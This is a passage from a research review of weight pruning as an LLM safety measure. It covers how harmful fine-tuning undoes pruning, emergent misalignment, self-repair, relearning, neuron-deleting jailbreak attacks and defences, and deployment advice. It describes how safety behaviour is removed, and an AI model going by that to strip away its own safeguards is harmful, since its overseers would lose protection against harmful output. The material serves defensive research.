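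### After harmless fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned original and pruned models on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests with no further attack. After this training, the pruned models were less harmful than the originals by 88% for Llama-3.1-8B, 59% for Qwen2.5-14B and 32% for Qwen2.5-32B.

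Those percentages compare two models that have both become more harmful. A developer who prunes a model and then adapts it will also want to know how it compares with the model before either step. The translation tests included a control with the original English requests, which gives scores for the models before fine-tuning:

| Model | Original | Pruned | Original, fine-tuned | Pruned, fine-tuned |
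|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.011 | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.013 | 0.224 | 0.153 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data multiplied the pruned models' harmfulness scores by between 7 and 12. It brought the pruned Llama and Qwen2.5-14B back to roughly the original models' starting scores, and left the pruned Qwen2.5-32B more harmful than its original. Pruning still helped, since fine-tuning the original Llama raised its score to 0.300. But safety tests run before fine-tuning don't apply to the fine-tuned model, so a company that adapts a pruned model has to repeat them.

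### After training on harmful examples

Someone who wants harmful answers can train a model to give them. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers, hand-picked from a public collection. To make the test hard, they chose the training settings that raised the harmfulness score most. Training restored much of the models' ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues write in the main text that it "largely restores" this ability and in the appendix that it does so "partially". Both descriptions fit, depending on how one measures the answers.

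The retrained models' StrongREJECT scores came close to those of unpruned models with the same training. But when Orgad and colleagues read the answers, some had the form of a harmful reply without the content. The unpruned Llama designed a tool for writing fake reviews, with details of how it would invent reviewers. The pruned Llama gave only the tool's name and a one-sentence description of its purpose. The answers scored 0.95 and 0.81 respectively, a small gap given how much less the pruned model's answer contained.

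In another case, when asked for a poem about the positive side of the genocide committed during the Second World War, the unpruned model praised the genocide and the pruned model condemned it. StrongREJECT wrongly scored the condemnation as more harmful (0.47) than the praise (0.36).

The researchers therefore had a judge model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10, not counting the opening they had supplied. The median for unpruned models was 9. Pruned models received more scores between 1 and 4, so their answers were less useful on average. The researchers used only one judge and reported no check against human ratings, but the examples suggest that its scores come closer to measuring how much an answer would help such a user.

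The return of specific answers is the best evidence that the knowledge survived pruning. Thirty examples can teach a model to comply and show it what a harmful answer looks like, but they can't teach it chemistry, programming and the weaknesses of payment systems. If a retrained model gives correct details about a subject that the examples didn't cover, it must have had those details already. So the claim that the model no longer holds the knowledge is wrong for much of what Orgad and colleagues tested.

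The missing details are harder to interpret, because pruning may have damaged some knowledge, or 30 examples may be too few to restore full access to it. Training with 100, 300 and 1,000 examples would help distinguish these explanations. If usefulness climbed back to 9 on subjects that none of the examples covered, that would mean pruning had only made the knowledge harder to reach. So far, the result for 30 examples shows how much a small effort can recover, and a larger effort might recover more. Orgad and colleagues also note that later tests found weaknesses in several earlier defences meant to go beyond ordinary safety training.

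Anyone who holds a model's weights can also prune its safety behaviour instead of retraining it.

### Harm that spreads from narrow training

Pruning before fine-tuning can also limit emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider stealing from him to gain leverage.

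Orgad and colleagues studied this with three sets of 6,000 examples, covering bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 5,000 examples from one set and had the copy answer the prompts from the other 1,000. They used B-TAP on those answers to choose weights, deleted those weights from the original model, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

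After training on narrow bad advice, the pruned models gave fewer malicious answers to unrelated questions than the unpruned ones. Removing weights chosen using one subject often helped even when the training covered another, but removing random weights did not. The pruned models still learned the bad advice itself as well as the unpruned ones, even on the 1,000 prompts used to choose the weights.

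Deleting the weights chosen for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by a smaller amount. A developer who prunes a model against harmful requests therefore can't rely on that pruning to protect against harm that later training introduces in a different way.

### Compensation inside the network

Even without retraining, other parts of a network may make up for a deleted one, an effect researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in experiments on factual recall, where switching off one part of a model changed the output less than expected. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect in many later layers of several models, but finds it imperfect and noisy.

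Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this isn't a response to damage at all. In their account, some components already work against a signal in the intact model, and removing the signal also removes their opposition. They test this by changing the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for absent and −1 for reversed, a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

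$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is the component's contribution without the signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that contribution depends on the signal. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight.

Suppose a signal adds 1.0 to an answer's score, and a counterweight with $\gamma = -0.3$ and no contribution of its own subtracts 0.3, for a total of 0.7. Deleting the signal also removes the counterweight's effect, so the total falls to 0. A researcher who looks only at the signal would expect the total to fall by 1.0, to −0.3. The network therefore seems to have repaired 0.3 of the damage, although no component changed how it responds to its input.

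Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried more than half of each model's verdict. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 depended reliably on those neurons, and 52 of those 68 counteracted them. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well. They did not see the flat response followed by a rise that would be expected from a component that switched on only after damage. But they studied one-word verdicts and had picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for true and false. It is unknown whether components counteract the signal in the same way when a model writes long harmful answers.

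If they do, self-repair matters less for the return of harm than its name suggests. This compensation happens while the model computes an answer, so any test of a pruned model already includes it, and it can't grow stronger later while the weights stay fixed. B-TAP's gradient also follows a weight's effect through all later layers, so it accounts for layers that consistently offset part of that effect. In the example, it would predict a fall of 0.7, not 1.0. However, the gradient can miss a backup that starts working only when the original signal is gone. Such backups could be one reason a pruned model still writes some harmful answers.

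### How training refills the gaps

Setting a weight to zero doesn't stop later training from changing it, because a zero weight can still have a gradient. If the gradient of a zeroed weight is −0.4 and the step size is 0.001, the first training step moves the weight to 0.0004. Many more steps in the same direction could restore the weight's old function.

A developer can prevent this by applying the pruning mask again after every step:

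$$\theta \leftarrow m \odot \left(\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)\right)$$

The pruned parameters stay at zero during further training only if whoever trains the model applies a mask that keeps them there, and someone who downloads the model can leave the mask out.

Fine-tuning with LoRA can also make pruned weights nonzero in effect. LoRA leaves the original matrix frozen but adds a number at each position, and that number is rarely zero. Orgad and colleagues used LoRA for their harmless fine-tuning, so in any pruned matrix that it adapted, most of the deleted weights were probably no longer zero in effect. To keep them at zero, a developer has to apply the pruning mask to the combined matrix.

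How easily training can restore a pruned neuron depends on which of its weights were removed. If pruning removes only the neuron's output weights, as beam pruning would under the more plausible reading of its formula, the neuron still responds to the text, and training can use that response to rebuild the output. If pruning also removes the input weights, the neuron neither responds to the text nor affects the answer. In the usual designs, the gradients of all these weights are then zero, so ordinary training can't restore the neuron, though LoRA still could.

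Even when every deleted weight is held at zero, the rest of the network can still learn. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied this in small language models they had trained to find names of people, places and organisations. They ranked each model's neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and deleted the top half. This reduced the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised the score to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

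Lo and colleagues found that when the concept returned, it moved towards earlier layers, and that the neurons which took it over had often responded to similar concepts before. These neurons also kept some of their old function, so deleting them in a second round would remove something useful too. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko saw a similar shift during preference training, when other neurons took over refusals.

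This older study is only a rough guide to whether harmful answers can return. The models were tiny by current standards, and the retraining used ordinary data for the same task, which helps far more than 30 examples would. The study may also have selected neurons imprecisely, since deleting random neurons from DistilGPT2 hurt performance more than deleting the selected ones. But DistilBERT recovered quickly even after losing half its neurons and almost all of its performance. B-TAP deletes at most about one weight in 100,000, which leaves nearly the whole network available for relearning.

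A developer who wants to claim that a pruned model no longer holds some knowledge needs to compare it with a model that never had it. One way is to train two small models that differ only in whether their pretraining data covered the subject, prune the one trained on it, and then teach the subject to both. If the pruned model needs 30 examples and the other needs 30,000, the knowledge was still there. If both need about the same number, pruning has come close to erasing it. Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Si and colleagues ran such a comparison, and it would be very expensive with a large commercial model because it would require pretraining a second model without the subject.

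## Choosing pruning, preference training or both

Later training can undo much of what pruning achieves, so a developer has to decide both whether and when to prune. Pruning needs less memory and fewer examples than preference training, but it can't show a model what a good answer looks like. Several studies combine the two by pruning before, during or after another round of training.

### What each method needs

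| | Preference training (DPO) | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | the weights, or a provider that trains on uploaded data | the weights |
| Examples | pairs of better and worse answers, about 1,000 in a small run | harmful and ordinary answers, from 32 to 412 of each |
| Memory, 7 billion parameters | 36 GB with LoRA | 18 GB without gradients |
| How developers define harm | pair by pair, so exceptions are possible | through a classifier or a collection of harmful requests |

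Si and colleagues don't report how long their DPO run took, so their paper can't show how much time pruning saves over preference training. They do report times for Circuit Breakers, their other fine-tuning baseline. They ran all of these experiments on an A100, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory:

| Model | Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | greedy pruning | 18 GB | 455 s |
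| | beam pruning | 18 GB | 2,457 s |
| | Circuit Breakers | 36 GB | 1,200 s |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | beam pruning | 29 GB | 5,758 s |
| | Circuit Breakers | 59 GB | 1,500 s |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | beam pruning | 48 GB | 16,722 s |
| | Circuit Breakers | 65 GB | 2,040 s |

Greedy pruning is quick, but beam pruning took twice as long as Circuit Breakers on the smallest model and eight times as long on the largest. The memory saving also falls from half on the two smaller models to about a quarter on Mistral-Small.

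The figures for Circuit Breakers are doubtful. Another table in the same paper lists its memory use on Mistral-7B as 18 GB, which would leave pruning with no memory advantage. Si and colleagues also say they downloaded a finished Circuit Breakers version of Mistral-7B, so it's unclear which training run took the 1,200 seconds.

Pruning also requires two other models, whose memory isn't included in the 18 GB. Llama Guard 4, which labels the answers, has 12 billion parameters and takes up 24 GB at two bytes per parameter. The judge model that rates utility has 27 billion and takes up 54 GB. Someone with a single 24 GB card could prune Mistral-7B, but would have to compress both of these models or run them elsewhere.

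Training a small model isn't very expensive either. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B supervised safety training with LoRA, making 20 passes through 5,000 examples. This took 55 minutes and 35 GB of memory on one H100. If a firm can rent an H100 for an afternoon, cost alone is a weak reason to prefer pruning.

### What deletion can't teach

Suppose a parent asks how many painkiller tablets would be dangerous for a toddler who has just opened the packet. A good answer tells the parent to call a poison line at once and lists what to have ready for the call. A model might give a bare list of doses 60% of the time, refuse 39% of the time and give the good answer 1% of the time. If pruning removed the list of doses and left the ratio of the other two responses unchanged, the model would refuse 97.5% of the time and give the good answer 2.5%.

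Preference training can use the good answer as chosen and the other two as rejected. It can also teach a tone, or a rule that hospital staff may ask about lethal doses while the general public gets a more cautious reply. Pruning can't do any of this, because its examples only mark which behaviour to weaken and which to protect.

A pruned model also depends on earlier training for its refusals. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, pruned models that could no longer refuse often wrote incoherent text. A developer who wants polite refusals that offer a useful alternative therefore has to train the model to write them.

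Pruning makes most sense as an addition to preference training, when a model already handles most requests well but still gives a kind of answer its developer wants to make rarer.

### Pruning before fine-tuning

A developer who expects flawed training data could prune the model before training on that data. Orgad and colleagues followed this order in their experiments on emergent misalignment. They chose which weights to prune using answers from a throwaway copy of the model that they had already fine-tuned on bad advice.

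Each model answered eight open-ended questions in two formats, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and was unrelated to the training subject. The last condition matters because a model trained on risky financial advice could give a bad answer to "How do I make a quick buck?" without having generalised beyond finance.

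Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment in every combination of model and subject tested. One example compared answers to the same question from unpruned and pruned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after training on advice about extreme sports. The unpruned model suggested selling counterfeit goods using false reviews and then vanishing, and scored 7 for alignment. The pruned model suggested buying cheap items online and reselling them at auction, and scored 80.

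The procedure requires two rounds of fine-tuning, and the pruned model still learns the bad advice itself. If the developer knows which examples are bad, removing them is simpler and fixes both problems. Pruning is more useful when nobody can check all the data. Pruning weights chosen with examples from one subject often helps with another, so a developer could choose weights using known bad examples and prune them before training on data that may contain unknown ones. Testing this on a mix of good and bad examples would be valuable, because Orgad and colleagues used training sets that contained only bad advice.

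Pruning can reduce performance in unexpected areas. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, deleting weights selected using extreme-sports answers significantly lowered coding scores. Orgad and colleagues suspect that their particular settings caused the drop, and they may be right, but a developer who tested only sports and general knowledge would have missed it.

### Switching off safety neurons during training

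Dashtbani and Dmitrienko instead prune the neurons behind refusals, switching them off during DPO so that refusals come to depend on more of the network. This should make refusals harder for attackers to remove.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko find the neurons with TwinBreak, an attack that uses pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It compares how strongly each neuron responds to the two prompts and selects the 1% of neurons with the largest average difference across pairs. It then deletes them and repeats the search, up to five times. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko freeze the selected neurons and switch them off in stages, starting with the most important. They switch all the neurons back on when training ends. The training data consists of 1,000 safety preference examples, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 harmless prompts that look suspicious.

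They then attacked the models again. The first three columns below give StrongREJECT scores before and after the defence. NeuroStrike is another attack that deletes neurons, and the third attack removes a single direction linked to refusal from the model's internal state. The last column gives the average success rate of harmful requests reworded in ten ways, such as role play or an appeal to authority.

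| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

The gains on reworded requests are the most interesting, because the training data contained no such attacks. Running TwinBreak's search for 15 rounds instead of 5 raised its scores, but only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

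DPO could have produced these gains without any pruning, so Dashtbani and Dmitrienko repeated the training on Gemma with different parts of the method removed:

| Version of the training | TwinBreak score |
|---|---|
| no defence | 0.71 |
| DPO with no neurons switched off | 0.52 |
| DPO with random neurons switched off | 0.50 |
| DPO with all the safety neurons off from the start | 0.38 |
| DPO with the safety neurons switched off in stages | 0.23 |

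DPO alone lowered the score by 0.19, and switching off the safety neurons in stages lowered it by 0.48. This is the clearest evidence so far that pruning can add to preference training on the same data. But it comes from one small model, and the result depends on when training stops. The score was 0.32 after four passes through the data and 0.45 after one.

The models lost little utility. Most benchmark scores rose or fell by less than four points, and scores on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points. The models refused between 1 and 4 of 100 harmless prompts that looked suspicious. These prompts came from the same collection of 250 as the 150 harmless prompts used in training, which made the test easier.

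The finished model keeps all its original neurons, and the method does not delete the parameters that produce harmful answers. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also place harmful fine-tuning outside the scope of their defence. Someone who downloads such a model could still try to train the refusals away, and the paper gives no reason to expect this to fail.

Combining their method with B-TAP would be a natural next experiment. Their method would spread refusals across the network, and B-TAP would then weaken the harmful answers that those refusals block. But more widely spread refusals might share more weights with ordinary answers, so the result is hard to predict.

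### Pruning after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues study services that fine-tune a model on customers' data. A few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. Many defences change the safety training or the fine-tuning, and the four that Huang and colleagues tested weakened when fine-tuning used a high learning rate or many passes through the data. Their method, Antidote, prunes the model once, after fine-tuning.

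This method scores every weight with Wanda on 2,000 harmful examples and deletes the highest-scoring ones. It has no preservation set, so nothing protects weights that also matter for ordinary answers. The paper gives 20% as the usual share of weights deleted, but its main results match those it lists elsewhere for 10%. Either share is thousands of times larger than the share B-TAP deletes.

In the main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to judge whether film reviews were positive, with different shares of harmful examples mixed in. "Flagged" is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model considered unsafe:

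| Harmful share of the data | Flagged, no defence | Flagged, Antidote | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 61.2% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 79.4% | 64.6% | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| 50% | 80.2% | 64.5% | 93.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 73.5% | 60.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

On average, Antidote lowered harm by 12.6 points and accuracy by about 2, according to the paper's table. (The paper's text gives 11.56 and 1.45 for the same comparison.) Most people would still call the resulting model unsafe, since well over half of its answers to harmful requests counted as harmful. For customers whose data was clean, Antidote lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and didn't reduce harm.

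Judging film reviews is also easy for a damaged model. On school mathematics problems, which need several correct steps in a row, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 16.1%, a relative drop of about a quarter.

The claim that Antidote doesn't depend on the training settings is partly right. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of passes through the mathematics data from 1 to 40, the share of flagged answers stayed between 61.5% and 66.8% with Antidote, but rose from 55.4% to 75.0% with Lisa, a defence that works during fine-tuning. The learning rate affected Antidote more, with the flagged share rising from 53.5% at the lowest rate to 68.8% at the highest, although the model had hardly learned any mathematics at the lowest rate.

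It is less clear that Antidote finds harmful parameters. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on harmless data instead of harmful data, the average share of flagged answers rose only from 67.4% to 68.5%. Without any defence, it was about 79% in the main test at the same levels of contamination. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deleting influential weights of any kind. Deleting so many weights may weaken both the harmful behaviour and the useful skills that the model learned in fine-tuning, which would also explain the loss in mathematics.

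SPLoRA, a method from 2025, removes only the parts of the LoRA adapter that weaken the model's safety and leaves the original weights unchanged. This suits a service that keeps one shared model and a small adapter for each customer, because the service doesn't have to store a separately pruned copy of the whole model.

### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

All of these methods search a trained network for the weights behind harmful outputs. A developer who controls pretraining could instead choose beforehand which part of the network will store dangerous knowledge, then delete that part later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) studies this approach, known as knowledge localization, as a way to remove capabilities.

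In a simple version, the developer reserves a group of parameters $\theta_R$ and labels the training documents on a dangerous subject. A labelled document changes only the reserved group:

$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta \nabla_{\theta_R} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{rest}}$$

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters, $\theta_R$, to zero. The rest of the network needs some training with those parameters switched off so that it learns to work without them. Otherwise, deleting them could damage ordinary answers too.

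An alternative to localizing dangerous knowledge in reserved parameters is to leave the dangerous documents out of the training data. Both approaches need labels, and both have trouble with documents the labels miss. If 1% of the documents on making a toxin go unlabelled, a filtered model learns from that 1%. A localized model might do better if its reserved parameters already handle the subject, because the rest of the network would then learn less from the unlabelled documents.

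Localization could support a stronger claim than B-TAP can, because it aims to remove knowledge and not only to stop the model from writing harmful answers. One test of that claim would be whether the model relearns the subject any faster than a model that never saw it. However, localization doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, and many subjects are both useful and dangerous. For example, deleting everything a model knows about viruses would also make it useless to a vaccine laboratory.

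### Three cases

The evidence for pruning as a safety measure comes from research copies of open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The papers by Si et al., Orgad et al., Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, and Huang et al. describe no deployed product that uses it. Orgad et al. say that practical use would first require tests on larger models, a way to repair the damage to harmless answers on related subjects, and a way to fit pruning into existing safety training. The advice below therefore relies partly on judgement about untested combinations.

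**A small firm with an open model.** Suppose a shop that sells garden chemicals has one 24 GB graphics card and wants a 7-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions. The shop should start with a model that already has thorough preference training, fine-tune it if necessary, and only then test it for harmful answers. If these are rare, the shop should leave the weights unchanged.

If they aren't rare, a safety instruction in front of each request is the easiest option to try. The long instruction that Si and colleagues tested added about 46 milliseconds of processing per request on Mistral-7B, so after roughly 10,000 requests it would have used more computing time than greedy pruning. Pruning is therefore worth trying, with plenty of harmless questions about weedkiller and slug pellets among the safe examples. The shop should also rent a larger GPU and try a small DPO run on the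 same questions. It should keep whichever version still answers its customers at an acceptable level of harm. I expect that to be the DPO version fairly often, given how pruning affects neighbouring subjects.

**A developer with a full training pipeline** should rely mainly on preference training, because it has the data and staff to teach the model how to handle borderline requests. Running B-TAP with refusals disabled after each training stage would show whether training is changing the model's ability to write harmful answers or only adding refusals.

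If the developer plans to release the weights, switching off safety neurons during DPO is worth testing, since anyone can attack a public model by pruning it. For a few subjects with extreme risks, such as biological weapons, filtering or localization during pretraining will probably work better than searching for the weights to prune afterwards. If the developer prunes the final model, it should do so after DPO, when harmful answers are easiest to separate from useful ones. A short extra round of preference training could then reduce wrongful refusals if it keeps the deleted weights at zero.

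**A service that lets customers fine-tune models.** The service should screen the uploaded data, then test every fine-tuned model before a customer can use it. It should use Antidote selectively, mainly because the method would reduce accuracy without benefiting customers whose data is clean. Time is a weaker reason, since Antidote takes about two and a half minutes per model, or about 40 hours for 1,000 models on one card.

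The service could therefore prune only the models that fail its safety test, then test them again. Many would probably still fail, since Antidote left 60% or more of answers harmful. The service should refuse to deploy those models, or remove the harmful examples and repeat the fine-tuning from the original weights. Unlike a developer who publishes a model, the service keeps the weights, so customers can't undo the pruning themselves.
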